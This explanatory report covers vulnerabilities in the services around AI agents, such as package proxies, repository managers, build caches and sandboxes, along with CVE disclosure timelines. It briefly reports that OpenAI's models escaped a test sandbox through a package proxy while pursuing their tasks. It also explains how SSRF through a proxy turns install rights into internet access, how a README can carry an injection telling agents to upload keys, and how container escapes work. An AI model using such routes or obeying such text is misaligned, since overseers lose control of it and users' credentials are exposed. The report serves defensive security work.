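# Vulnerabilities in the Developer Infrastructure Around AI Agents

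## What stands between an agent and the outside world

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools, so it can act on computers as well as write text. The model writes a command, a program executes it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. Almost all of this happens outside the model. Packages come from one server, code executes on another, and credentials are stored on a third. Most of these services are developer products that companies ran for human programmers before agents existed. A supporting service is any software, other than the model and the task itself, that an agent's work passes through.

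Developers confine an agent by letting it reach only the supporting services. How well this confinement works therefore depends partly on how many flaws those services contain, how quickly vendors fix them, and how quickly operators install the fixes.

### One coding task, service by service

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a web application. The agent needs to get the source code, install a missing package, run the tests and inspect the database. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the documentation for hosted sessions of its coding agent Claude Code, is detailed enough to trace these steps.

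The agent works in a sandbox, an environment that should limit what the code inside it can read, change or reach. Here, each session gets a fresh virtual machine as its sandbox. A code-execution service, which runs code written by a model or a user, supplies the machine and must keep the code from getting out of it.

The session fetches the source code through a separate proxy for GitHub, the code-hosting site. The machine holds only a limited credential, which the proxy checks and replaces with the user's real token, so the agent never has the real token and cannot leak it. The proxy also accepts uploads only to the branch in use. But because it handles real tokens for many sessions, a flaw in the proxy would matter far more than a flaw in one machine.

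Next the model writes a command to install the package. Anthropic's default setting lets the machine download directly from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Many companies put a repository manager, also called a package proxy, in between. This server stores packages and fetches them from public registries for internal machines. It needs outbound network access and often has logins for private packages, and every machine behind it installs what it serves.

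The tests run inside the sandbox, but the sandbox starts with files from earlier sessions. After the first session's setup, Anthropic takes a snapshot of the disk and starts later sessions from it for about seven days. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes a similar arrangement for the agent Codex. OpenAI keeps the state for up to 12 hours and, for business customers, shares it among everyone with access to the environment. Both are build caches, which store earlier build results or dependencies so that later builds can reuse them and save time. Cache poisoning means getting false content into such a store, so that later users receive it as genuine.

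Finally, the agent needs a database. If test data is enough, it can start the copy of PostgreSQL that comes with the machine, and nothing leaves the sandbox. To reach the company's real database, it would probably use a tool server, a program that offers an agent functions such as reading files or querying a database. The tool server needs a login to that database. Agents and tool servers commonly communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. In Anthropic's sessions, traffic to hosted MCP connectors travels through Anthropic's servers, so the session's list of allowed domains does not apply to it.

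| Service | Part in the task | Credentials | Outbound access | Content that others reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-execution service | Runs commands and tests | Whatever the user puts in the session | Depends on the network policy | Base images |
| Code-host proxy | Fetches and uploads source code | Users' real tokens | To the code host | The repository |
| Repository manager | Supplies packages | Logins for private packages | To public registries, sometimes anywhere | Every stored package |
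| Build cache | Supplies earlier results | None by design; stray secrets in saved files | Usually none of its own | Everything in it |
| Tool server | Queries the database | Database login | To the systems it serves | Whatever it writes back |

The two companies handle secrets differently. OpenAI gives them to the setup scripts and removes them before the agent starts. Anthropic has no dedicated secrets store for these sessions yet and warns that anyone who uses an environment can read its variables.

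### How a sandbox with "no internet" reaches the internet

"No internet" normally means that the machine cannot open connections to public addresses. The servers it can talk to may still be able to.

In January 2026, the software developer Simon Willison found that the container in which ChatGPT ran code could not make outbound requests but could still install Python and JavaScript packages. *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (Willison, 2026) reports that the container's settings pointed to a package proxy inside OpenAI, with the login name "reader". When the installer requested a package, the proxy downloaded it from the public registry and returned a copy. The sandbox could therefore trigger requests to the internet without sending them itself. In a later post on OpenAI's forum, *Package installation broken in ChatGPT containers*, a user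 found the same proxy returning errors.

A package proxy becomes a security problem if somebody can make it fetch things other than packages. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a flaw that lets a user make a server send requests to places the user should not reach. In a package proxy, it can turn permission to install packages into something close to general internet access. OpenAI's models left a test sandbox through a package proxy in July 2026. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes that an allowlist gives a workload the reach of every listed service it can take over. GitLab, which sells developer infrastructure, sees the same structure in hosted sandboxes, tool servers and the machines that build and test code automatically. It advises letting the proxy contact only the registries it serves, and treating any service that untrusted code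 can reach as though it faced the internet.

Sandboxes keep the proxy mostly because a coding agent that cannot install packages is not much use. Docker's *Policies* describes sandboxes that block outbound web traffic unless a rule allows it, but the "Balanced" policy allows package managers, code hosts and container registries. Under Anthropic's *Network requirements*, users can switch off every group of allowed domains for the analysis sandbox except package management. Codex instead gives setup scripts internet access to install dependencies, but the connection is off by default once the agent starts. This suits tasks whose dependencies are known in advance, but works less well if the agent discovers halfway through that it needs something else.

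The package proxy is also a reasonable idea. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends private package tools to data scientists as a security measure because they let a company approve and check packages. The proxy replaces many destinations with one, which improves security if the proxy itself is secure.

A shared package proxy can connect agents that look separate. A company might run thousands of sandboxes that cannot connect to one another but all use the same proxy. If agents can write to it, one can leave something there for another to read. Anyone who gains administrator rights to the proxy can change what all the agents install. Shared logins make this worse because the proxy then has no good way to tell the agents apart. In the research environment where the July incident began, OpenAI had given many workloads the same login to Artifactory, a repository manager from JFrog.

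### A flaw, a wrong setting and a hostile text

Discussions of unsafe agents tend to run three troubles together, and the package proxy can illustrate all of them.

If the proxy accepts a forged login token, the product has a flaw that a corrected version can fix. If the product works properly but an administrator has given every agent an account that can overwrite packages, the administrator has to change the setting, because a new version won't fix it. An attack can also succeed when both the product and its settings are in order. For example, the proxy may correctly deliver a package's README file that contains instructions for AI agents to upload the user's keys. An agent that follows them has fallen to prompt injection, hostile text that misleads the model. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives web pages and dependency READMEs as examples of such text.

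Hostile text can steer an agent towards a flaw, but an agent can also reach one without it. The agents in the OpenAI incident were trying to finish their tasks. From here on, this report covers flaws and misconfigurations.

The public record treats those two unequally. Its main part is the CVE catalogue, in which each known vulnerability has its own number. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that somebody can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Insecure default settings should normally count, but a well-documented change that an authorised user makes should not. So a server that ships with no password will probably have an entry, while one whose administrator removed the password will not, although both are equally exposed. The rules also advise against assigning numbers to vulnerabilities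 in software that was never publicly available, so a gateway that an AI company wrote for its own use can have serious flaws that never appear in the catalogue.

### How a flaw gets a number, a score and a notice

Someone outside the vendor often finds the flaw and reports it privately. The vendor then has an agreed period, called the embargo, to prepare a fix before the details become public. The parties follow custom at this stage because the CVE Program does not require any particular disclosure policy.

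A CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that the program authorises for a defined range of products, assigns the number. The authority with the most appropriate range, often the vendor itself, has the first chance to assign one. If a flaw is already public and that authority refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have another authority number it. After disclosing a flaw it has numbered, an authority should publish the catalogue record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. These time limits start at disclosure, and the vendor's own policy determines how long it may hold a private report before then.

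A count of CVEs is a poor measure of how dangerous a product is, because flaws that a vendor can fix independently should get separate numbers, while a single flaw in code shared by a dozen products gets only one. A CVE number also doesn't show whether a fix exists, since authorities should assign one either way, and the year in it may be the year someone reserved it.

A CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Until 2026 many flaws had two scores, one from the numbering authority and one from the US standards agency NIST, whose National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds detail to CVE records. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) stopped trying to analyse them all. Since 15 April 2026 it has not routinely added its own score when the authority has supplied one. According to SecurityWeek, NIST still prioritises flaws that are in the KEV catalog, in software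 that federal agencies use, or in software that a federal order defines as critical. A small open-source tool server will often fall outside all three categories, so the numbering authority's score is the only one its flaws receive.

The KEV catalog is the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. A high CVSS score means an attack could do great damage, whether or not one has happened. A zero-day is a flaw that somebody finds or uses before the vendor has a fix.

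The last step is the advisory, the public notice of which versions are affected and which are safe. It can appear in different places on different dates. GitHub runs a large advisory database that feeds automatic alerts to developers, but its staff review only some of the advisories it receives. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*, counted 288,604 advisories up to August 2025, of which GitHub had reviewed 23,563. Some of the rest were waiting for review, and others concerned software that GitHub does not cover or described no valid flaw. GitHub reviewed advisories faster when maintainers had first published them on GitHub than when they came through the NVD. A person reading the vendor's website may therefore learn of a flaw well before a company that relies on alerts.

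### Four delays on one timeline

The dates below are invented, for an imaginary flaw in an imaginary package proxy.

| Invented date | Event | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | A researcher reports the flaw privately | |
| 20 March | A developer commits the fix to the public source code | |
| 1 April | The vendor releases a corrected version | Report-to-fix time: 30 days |
| 15 April | The vendor publishes the advisory | Fix-to-advisory gap: 14 days |
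| 18 April | Somebody records the first attack | Time to exploitation: 3 days |
| 1 May | A survey finds 400 of 1,000 installations still vulnerable | Unpatched share after 30 days: 40% |

Report-to-fix time runs from the private report to the release of a corrected version. The fix-to-advisory gap runs from that release to the public notice of what it corrected. The unpatched share is the fraction of observed installations still vulnerable a stated time after the fix. Time to exploitation here means the number of days from the advisory to the first recorded attack. Some people count from the release instead, which would make it 17 days, so a figure is of little use without its starting point. An attack on 25 March would have used a zero-day. By 10 April a fix existed, so an attack then would not strictly have used one, but hardly any customer would have known there was a reason to install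 the fix.

A gap between fix and advisory lets customers who update routinely protect themselves before the details come out, and disclosure guidelines recommend keeping the word "vulnerability" out of the fix for that reason. But anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what changed, while customers who update only when warned stay exposed. The evidence suggests that most customers in effect wait for the warning, even if they don't intend to. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, followed 832 CVEs in Maven, the main package system for Java, into the projects that depended on the faulty libraries. In 85.3% of the 1,677 cases where they observed a project adopt the fix, it did so after disclosure.

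### Why the delays are hard to measure

The date a flaw was reported is often missing because the report was private. For *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) examined 94 flaws by hand, at about three hours each, and recovered the report, patch and disclosure dates for only about half. In six cases the report came after the patch, which suggests that the developers had fixed the flaw silently. The median time to a patch was 9 days and the median time to disclosure was 619 days, so a slow disclosure need not mean a slow repair. Long disclosure delays were built into the sample, however, because the researchers had selected flaws with at least a year between the first trace in the project and the public record.

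A product with several supported release branches has several fix dates. Suppose the vendor in the invented example fixes its newest branch on 1 April and an older one on 22 April. Report-to-fix time is then either 30 or 51 days, and customers on the older branch got the advisory a week before their fix. Researchers therefore have to choose which date to use. When an advisory listed several packages, Segal and colleagues used the patch date of the first package. Hasan and colleagues found that 23.9% of their CVEs needed more than one commit. They dated the fix from the earliest commit and the release from the first version that contained all the commits.

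Developers also commit fixes before the vulnerabilities are disclosed. The broadest figures come from *Pocevolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which found that 31,935 of 359,627 CVE records link to a patch on GitHub. Of the 26,803 records whose patches could be retrieved, 97.1% had a fix before disclosure, with a median gap of 18 days and a mean of 147. A minority of very long gaps raises the mean, so the median is the better guide to an ordinary case.

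The 97.1% figure gives the order of events only for open-source flaws that were fixed. Fewer than one record in eleven links to a GitHub patch, and those that do exclude unfixed flaws and most closed-source products. The figure also measures commits, while customers mostly install releases. For Maven, Hasan and colleagues had all the dates they needed for 593 CVEs. By their counts, the fix was in the source code before disclosure for 553 of these (93%), but a corrected release was out for only 487 (82%). For the remaining 66 of those 553, both the flaw and the fix were public, but ordinary users had no corrected release to install. Severity did not seem to shorten the wait. Where disclosure came first, a release for flaws rated "high" typically followed about two months later.

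The result differs again in the sample from *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of four common classes of flaw in npm packages. The median gap from corrected release to advisory was 64 days for advisories published in 2021 and has been between 1 and 5 days since 2023. The improvement looks real and is consistent with better coordination with maintainers, but it may not apply to repository managers or tool servers. A few projects also have a large influence on the recent figures. The five packages with the most advisories made up 7% of the total in 2021 and 32% in 2026, when a single AI agent, OpenClaw, had 56 advisories.

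The unpatched share is hard to measure because researchers cannot see every installation. Hasan and colleagues identified 44,450 pairings of a flaw with a dependent project, and observed the project adopting the update in 1,677 of them. The rest cannot all be counted as unpatched, because some projects may have updated without being observed. Among the observed updates, projects with automatic version updates were much faster, with a median of 10.4 days after release compared with 110.6 days for projects without the tool. Researchers can scan the public internet for server products, but these scans miss package proxies on private networks, where proxies serving sandboxes normally sit. Time to exploitation is even more uncertain, because an attack enters the record only if a victim notices it and somebody publishes it.

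Even a complete set of dates can mislead if the fix does not work. *X.js* tested the patches listed in advisories and found that for 94 of the 947, the original attack still succeeded on the supposedly safe version. Some of these may be clerical errors in the version number. But the newest releases of two packages were still vulnerable, and people were downloading them more than 980,000 and 500,000 times a week.

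## Repository managers before agents depended on them, 2016 to 2025

Most large repository managers run on JFrog's Artifactory or Sonatype's Nexus Repository. The flaws published in these products before 2026 are the best evidence of what operators could have known when they put agents behind the same software.

### How a repository manager works

A local repository holds packages that the company wrote itself. A remote repository stands in for a public registry, such as npm or Maven Central, the main registry for Java. A virtual repository joins several repositories under one address, so a build machine needs only one setting. These are JFrog's terms; Sonatype calls them hosted, proxy and group repositories.

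A remote repository checks its own storage first and contacts the public registry only for packages it doesn't have. This saves bandwidth, as the security researcher Michael Stepankin notes in GitHub's *Attacks on Maven proxy repositories*.

Typically, an anonymous visitor to a repository manager can download anything, a developer can also publish, and an administrator manages the rest. Programs usually log in with an access token, a string that the server issues and that gives anyone who holds it an account's permissions. In March 2020, somebody at the Eclipse Foundation committed the credentials for its Nexus server to a source repository, and the foundation learned of this only in February 2021. The credentials gave full control over every Maven repository on the server, according to Barbero (2021), although Nexus itself had worked correctly.

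With anonymous access, operators don't have to put a secret on every build machine. JFrog has disabled it by default for new installations since Artifactory 6.12.0 and 7.0.0. Nexus versions before 3.17.0 came with anonymous access enabled and a default administrator account, and at least half of the servers exposed to the internet had kept these defaults, according to Trend Micro's *Nexus Repository Manager Vulnerabilities CVE-2019-9629 and CVE-2019-9630 Could Expose Private Artifacts*.

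A download request to a remote repository also makes the company's server fetch the file from a public registry and store it. A visitor who can download without an account can therefore add a file to the server by publishing it on the registry, where almost anyone can publish, and then requesting it.

### Why useful features produce flaws

A remote repository fetches files from web addresses. If a user can influence the address and the server doesn't check it properly, the result is server-side request forgery (SSRF). Nexus had such a flaw in its remote repository configuration (CVE-2022-27907), and Harbor, a container image registry, had one in a button for testing notifications (CVE-2020-13788). SSRF does more damage in these products than in many others because they usually run inside a company network, next to services that trust local traffic.

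Packages are mostly compressed archives, and repository managers unpack them to index or display their contents. A file name in the archive can point outside the destination folder, a flaw called path traversal. Stepankin found this in Reposilite, a small open-source manager, where an archive could overwrite any file on the server (CVE-2024-36116). Most of the products he tested avoided the problem because they unpacked archives in memory and wrote nothing to disk.

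The manager also reads each package's metadata. Some formats store it in serialised form, which a program turns back into objects. If the program doesn't restrict which objects it builds, the metadata can make it build one that runs code. RubyGems, the package manager for Ruby, had this flaw in 2017 (CVE-2017-0903), and the code could run before any signature check. Artifactory had the same kind of flaw in 2022.

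Authorisation errors come largely from the number of package formats. Each format has its own protocol, so programmers write permission checks repeatedly and sometimes miss one or put it in the wrong place. Alvaro Muñoz of GitHub's security team found a misplaced check in the Nexus code for group repositories of Go packages. Nexus validated a user's submitted settings before checking whether that user was allowed to submit them, and the validation step could execute code. Any logged-in user could therefore run code on the server. GitHub Security Lab's *GHSL-2020-011* describes the flaw, which became CVE-2020-10199.

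Nexus 2 and Reposilite had a simpler weakness in their web interfaces. Both displayed package contents from the same web address as the administrator's console, so when an administrator opened a package's contents, a script inside could act with the administrator's permissions.

### Artifactory's published record

JFrog lists 19 Artifactory advisories from before 2026, the earliest from December 2021. The table gives the fixed version for self-hosted installations, taken from the newest branch JFrog names.

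| Published | CVE | JFrog's rating | Flaw and effect | Corrected version | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Dec 2021 | CVE-2021-3860 | High | Database injection by an ordinary user | 7.25.4 | A customer |
| 2 Mar 2022 | CVE-2021-45074 | Medium | User can delete others' login tokens | 7.29.3 | Michelin |
| 2 Mar 2022 | CVE-2021-46270 | Low | Project administrator can list all repositories | 7.31.10 | Michelin |
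| 12 May 2022 | CVE-2022-0573 | High | Unsafe deserialisation; ordinary user can run code | 7.36.1 | Apple |
| 18 May 2022 | CVE-2021-41834 | Medium | Ordinary user can copy any package | 7.28.0 | Michelin |
| 18 May 2022 | CVE-2021-45730 | Medium | Project administrator can change global layouts | 7.31.10 | Michelin |
| 5 Jul 2022 | CVE-2021-23163 | Low | Forged requests through a user's browser | 7.33.6 | Michelin |
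| 5 Jul 2022 | CVE-2021-46687 | Medium | Project administrator can read sensitive data | 7.31.10 | Michelin |
| 5 Jul 2022 | CVE-2021-45721 | Medium | Script injection in the web interface | 7.29.8 | Michelin |
| 2 Jan 2023 | CVE-2022-0668 | Medium | Login bypass that can raise privileges | 7.37.13 | Apple |
| 4 Oct 2023 | CVE-2023-42508 | Medium | Outsider can send altered emails | 7.68.7 | Blindspot Security |
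| 6 Mar 2024 | CVE-2023-42662 | Critical | Crafted link can expose a user's token | 7.71.8 | None given |
| 7 Mar 2024 | CVE-2023-42509 | Medium | Configuration errors can expose sensitive data | 7.77.3 | Apple |
| 7 Mar 2024 | CVE-2023-42661 | High | File write that can lead to running code | 7.77.3 | Apple |
| 13 Mar 2024 | CVE-2024-2247 | High | Script injection in the web interface | 7.77.7 | An individual |
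| 11 Apr 2024 | CVE-2024-3505 | Medium | Ordinary user can read proxy settings | 7.77.3 | A customer |
| 1 May 2024 | CVE-2024-4142 | Critical | Ordinary user can become administrator | 7.77.11 | Apple |
| 15 May 2024 | CVE-2024-2248 | Medium | Crafted link can take over an account | 7.84.7 | An individual |
| 5 Aug 2024 | CVE-2024-6915 | Critical | Cache poisoning | 7.90.6 | GitHub |

Twelve of the 19 flaws required an account of some kind, though anonymous access was enough for several of these. The worst example is CVE-2024-4142, which could have let a stranger become administrator on a server with anonymous access. None of the 19 is an SSRF flaw, although JFrog published several SSRF flaws in the summer of 2026. In 2025, the list gave operators good reason to worry about stolen tokens and users with too much power, but little to suggest that someone in a sandbox could make the server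 fetch arbitrary web pages.

JFrog gives neither the date of the private report nor the date of the corrected release, so the time from report to fix can't be calculated. Version numbers do allow a rough comparison of the gap between fix and advisory. On 12 May 2022, JFrog announced a flaw that it had fixed in version 7.36.1. Six days later it announced another that it had fixed in 7.28.0, an earlier release, so the gap was probably longer for the second flaw.

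JFrog updated its cloud customers' servers before it published the flaws. For two flaws, the table lists a later version than the one that fixed the cloud service. For example, JFrog fixed the email flaw in 7.66.0 for the cloud and in 7.68.7 for everyone else.

The cache-poisoning flaw of August 2024 is the most relevant to agents. A repository manager identifies the requested package from a web address. Stepankin found addresses that Artifactory and some public registries interpreted differently. Artifactory then stored the registry's response under the wrong name, so an attacker could replace one package's contents with another's. In his demonstration, Artifactory served the npm package is-odd in place of is-even. The npm client warned that the names differed but installed the package anyway. Checksums don't reliably prevent this, because the client gets them from the same server.

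The attack worked through npm and Docker's registry but not through Maven Central or PyPI, which handled such addresses safely. JFrog fixed eight release branches and advised anyone who could not upgrade to disable anonymous access or stop anonymous visitors from adding files to remote repositories. It paid Stepankin's team a $5,000 bounty, which went to charity.

### What an empty year can show

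JFrog published no Artifactory advisories between 5 August 2024 and 4 January 2026. *JFrog Artifactory*, stack.watch's automated tally of CVE records, also lists none for 2025.

If JFrog's version ranges are right, several flaws it announced in July 2026 affected every version of the product below 7.111.18, including 7.90.6, the release that fixed the cache poisoning in 2024. Customers were therefore running vulnerable software in 2025 that had no open advisories.

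The number of advisories in a year depends heavily on who is looking for flaws. Two people on Michelin's security team, Maxime Escourbiac and Maxence Schmitt, reported seven of the eight flaws that JFrog published in 2022. Without their reports, 2022 would have looked nearly empty as well. Nexus also had a quiet 2025, with two CVEs, but had 42 in 2026 up to early November, according to stack.watch's *Sonatype Nexus Repository Manager*. Sonatype's *Security Advisories* has at least 30 entries dated between 7 August and 2 December 2026. More searching is a likelier explanation for the increase than two competing products deteriorating in the same year.

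Filing practices can also reduce a year's count to zero. The same tally lists no Nexus flaws for 2024, although Sonatype fixed a serious one that May. Some reported flaws never receive a CVE. GitHub Security Lab's *GHSL-2020-013* describes a way for privileged Nexus users to run code on the server, but nobody assigned it a CVE, perhaps because the feature was meant to run scripts.

A year without advisories is some evidence that nobody was attacking the product on a large scale, since widespread break-ins would probably have forced one. It is very weak evidence about whether the code had vulnerabilities.

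### Nexus and the first mass attacks

The Nexus record has fuller dates, and for one flaw it shows what happened after publication.

| | CVE-2019-7238 | CVE-2020-10199 | CVE-2024-4956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Anyone who can reach the server can run code | Any account holder can run code | Anyone who can reach the server can read its files |
| Private report | Late December 2018 | Probably 3 February 2020 | Not public |
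| Fix | 3.15.0, 5 February 2019 | 3.21.2, by 23 March 2020 | 3.68.1, by 16 May 2024 |
| Advisory | 5 February 2019 | 23 March 2020, in full on 31 March | 16 May 2024 |
| Public exploit | By 28 February 2019 | By January 2021 | By 24 May 2024 |
| Evidence of attacks | Botnet software, 21 February 2019 | KEV catalog, 3 November 2021 | One unexplained entry |

Sonatype (2019) gave CVE-2019-7238 the maximum severity score of 10 and put the number of active Nexus servers at over 150,000. Sonatype took about six weeks to release a fix and published its advisory the same day. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found an exploit for the flaw in a sample of the botnet malware Hide 'N Seek that appeared sixteen days later. The sample's date shows that attackers had the exploit ready by then, but they may not have compromised a server until later. Sonatype did not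 add a botnet warning to its advisory until 12 June, nearly four months after the sample appeared.

A second family of malware, WatchBog, carried the same exploit by that summer, according to Tenable. Sonatype later wrote that most of its users had updated several times since the fix. Attackers evidently still expect to find some who have not. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists another attempt that a decoy server run by the Shadowserver Foundation recorded on 10 November 2026, more than seven years after the fix.

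The report date for CVE-2020-10199 is inferred from a related report, GitHub Security Lab's *GHSL-2020-015*, which Muñoz sent to Sonatype on 3 February 2020. If he sent both together, Sonatype took at most 49 days to fix CVE-2020-10199. *GHSL-2020-015* describes a way around Sonatype's fix for a 2018 flaw. Sonatype had tried to strip dangerous expressions from users' input, but Muñoz found forms that its filter missed.

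CISA added CVE-2020-10199 to the KEV catalog the day the catalog opened and gave federal agencies until 3 May 2022 to install the update, according to NVD's *CVE-2020-10199*. The fix was more than two years old by that deadline. Its advisory was one of at least four critical Nexus advisories about remote code execution between February 2019 and July 2020, including Sonatype's October 2019 notice for Nexus 2 and its July 2020 notice for Nexus 3.

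Sonatype learned of the 2024 flaw through its own bug bounty program. According to Wiz's *CVE-2024-4956*, an attacker needs only network access to exploit it. There is little evidence of attacks. A Russian state database entry, GCVE's *BDU:2024-05059 (CVE-2024-4956)*, marks the flaw as having caused incidents but gives no details.

### Dependency confusion

In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan announced that he had run his own code inside dozens of companies, including Apple and Microsoft, without breaking into their servers. He had learned the names of their private packages and published packages with the same names on public registries, and the companies' build systems installed his versions. This attack is called dependency confusion. Gerste, a researcher at the software company Sonar, counts it among the main ways to attack developers through their package managers.

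A virtual repository can make the mistake easy, because it puts private and public packages under one address. If the server always chooses the highest version number, anyone can replace the company's own package by publishing one with the same name and a higher number. The software is following its rules, so the problem falls somewhere between a flaw and a wrong setting, and maintainers have disagreed about which it is. Bundler, the dependency tool for Ruby, received CVE numbers for the same weakness years before Birsan's announcement (CVE-2013-0334 and CVE-2016-7954), while the maintainers of pip, the installer for Python, dispute theirs (CVE-2018-20225) because the documentation describes the behaviour.

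After 2021 it was hard to treat the choice of package source as a matter of convenience. The safe rule is that each package comes from exactly one source, and that the installation fails if that source is unavailable. Sonatype recommended enforcing such controls in repository managers, which is good advice but makes the server's configuration part of the defence. From version 3.8.1, Apache Maven by default no longer followed unencrypted links to further repositories named inside packages. Five years later, the EU's cybersecurity agency was still warning about dependency confusion in its package-manager guidance, ENISA (2026).

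### The same bugs in tool after tool

Repository managers share most of their problems with other packaging software. About two hundred public advisories against package managers and registries, the latest from 2026, fall into twenty recurring patterns, twelve in the tools on programmers' machines and eight in registries. Almost every tool has had vulnerabilities that fit at least half of the patterns that could apply to it.

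In the most common pattern, a tool unpacks an archive and writes files outside the intended folder. This flaw had a CVE number in 2007 and was still getting new ones in 2026. Several tools have three or four entries for it because each fix was partial, blocking one way of writing a path but not another, or correcting one archive format but not the next. In another common pattern, the client sends a login token to the wrong server, often when a registry redirects the client.

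The same flaws recur because the tools share very little code. Outside JavaScript, no two package managers use the same archive extractor with path checks, so each team makes the old mistakes independently. Of the two big repository managers, JFrog published SSRF flaws in its Terraform and CocoaPods support in July and August 2026, and Sonatype published the same class of flaw in the same two formats that December. Operators and developers can therefore learn a good deal about one product by reading a competitor's advisories.

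Some clients and registries share code, so a flaw in that code affects both. Flaws in how Composer, the package manager for PHP, handled source repositories let an attacker run commands on programmers' machines and on the public registry, Packagist.

These counts overrepresent products that customers install. A public registry is a service, and its operator may fix a flaw and publish only a blog post, or nothing at all. Design weaknesses also mostly go uncounted, such as the way many package managers run a package's installation script with all the user's permissions.

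### Why operators thought they could wait

Few operators published their reasons for leaving a repository manager unpatched. The main signs that people believed patching an internal server could wait are the old Nexus servers that attackers kept finding and official deadlines such as CISA's six months. That belief was understandable given what was public at the time.

When an advisory said an attacker needed "network access" to a server behind a company firewall, that meant the company's own staff. Most of the Artifactory flaws also required an account. There was no known campaign against Artifactory, and its first two flaws to enter the KEV catalog were added in August and September 2026. The botnets of 2019 had attacked Nexus servers that anyone on the internet could reach.

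Upgrading a repository manager caused disruption that everybody noticed, because builds stop while it is down. The March 2020 release of Nexus also switched off a scripting feature by default. In a comment on the announcement (Sonatype, 2020), an operator wrote that his team used those scripts to set up its servers and that he doubted the replacement could do everything they did. Sonatype replied that he could switch scripting back on if he trusted his administrators with the whole machine.

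A firewall does not keep hostile material away from an internal server that proxies public registries, because the server fetches and processes files that strangers wrote. Stepankin showed with Nexus 2 that an attacker could put a malicious package on a public registry and use it to attack the internal server that later fetched it.

The other assumption was that anyone with network access and a login was an employee. A coding agent in a sandbox can have both as soon as it starts, as agents in ChatGPT's containers did with the "reader" login.

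## Services that run code for models, 2023 to 2026

In early 2023, agents often had no sandbox. An application asked a language model to write code, then ran that code directly on the host with the application's own permissions. LangChain, a popular framework for building such applications, had a component for arithmetic in which the model turned a question into Python and LangChain executed it. Anyone who could put text into the question could try to make the model write other code, which LangChain would then run. The flaw entered the CVE catalogue in April 2023 as CVE-2023-29374, and LangChain's developers switched to a library that only evaluates mathematical expressions. A flaw in a second component, which solved word problems by writing short programs, followed that July as CVE-2023-36258.

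Auto-GPT, one of the first widely used agents, could run its code in a container, but one of its standard configurations let code inside the container change the file that defined the container. Code run by the agent could therefore take control of the host the next time somebody started Auto-GPT (CVE-2023-37273). Version 0.4.3 fixed this in mid-2023.

The 2023 mistake has recurred. Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents by connecting boxes on a screen, has an assistant that writes new components. Langflow checked each component by running the model's code on the server, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-82* (2026), which rates the flaw (CVE-2026-33873) 9.9 out of 10.

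### What each layer of isolation trusts

A program gets files, memory and network connections by making system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Isolation methods differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls and how much privileged software on the host the untrusted code can influence.

The lightest method is to run the code as an ordinary process with limits. An operator can give the process an account with few permissions, cap its time and memory, and block some system calls. Some products instead restrict the programming language, for example by removing the functions that start other programs. Both approaches rely on the host's kernel and on a complete list of restrictions, which is hard to write for a language as flexible as Python. n8n, a workflow tool that many companies use to build agents, had a language-level sandbox for Python until researchers found a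 way out of it (CVE-2025-68668). Version 2.0 runs such code in separate processes by default.

A container gives a group of processes its own view of the file system, the network and the other processes on the machine. All the containers on a machine still share the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw can expose every container. The operator also trusts the container runtime, the program that sets up each container. The runtime starts with high privileges on the host and has to close every route back to the host before it runs the untrusted code.

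A user-space kernel is a program that runs between the container and the host's kernel. gVisor, which Google released in 2018, handles most system calls itself and makes a much smaller set of calls to the host. The operator has to trust gVisor and the part of the host's kernel that gVisor still uses. System calls are slower under gVisor, and some software does not work.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and the processor helps separate it from the host. AWS released Firecracker, the best-known program for running microVMs, in 2018. Code that takes over the guest's kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To keep it there, the operator relies on the processor, Firecracker, KVM (the part of Linux that runs virtual machines) and whatever else on the host handles the guest's data, including its network traffic.

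Providers can stack these layers. The hosting company Vercel sells a code-execution service, Vercel Sandbox, that runs customers' code in a container inside a Firecracker microVM. Vercel (2026) treats only the microVM as a security boundary and assumes that hostile code has full control of the guest kernel. In August 2026, the company offered researchers up to $1 million for breaking the sandbox, but excluded container escapes that stayed inside the microVM.

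### Containers and graphics cards

Docker and most Kubernetes clusters start containers with a program called runc. A researcher at the security company Snyk found that runc could leave a container with access to the host's file system (CVE-2024-21626). A malicious container image could exploit the flaw, and code already inside a container could also exploit it in some circumstances. Snyk began disclosing the flaw privately in November 2023, and runc's maintainers released the fix, version 1.1.12, with the advisory on 31 January 2024.

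Three more runc flaws followed on 5 November 2025 (CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881). All three could let a container escape by writing to sensitive kernel settings on the host. The maintainers again published the advisories and the fixed versions, 1.2.8 and 1.3.3, on the same day.

To exploit the 2025 flaws, an attacker needs some control over how a container starts, usually through its image or the folders it shares with the host. An agent that builds and starts its own containers, as coding agents often do, has this control, but one that only runs commands in a container somebody else configured may not.

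A container needs the host's driver to use a graphics card, and another privileged program, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, connects the two while the container starts. Wiz found in 2024 that a malicious image could exploit the toolkit to reach the host's whole file system (CVE-2024-0132). It reported the flaw on 1 September, and NVIDIA had published a fix and a bulletin by 26 September. The fix was incomplete, so NVIDIA closed the gap with another release in February 2025, tracked under a new CVE.

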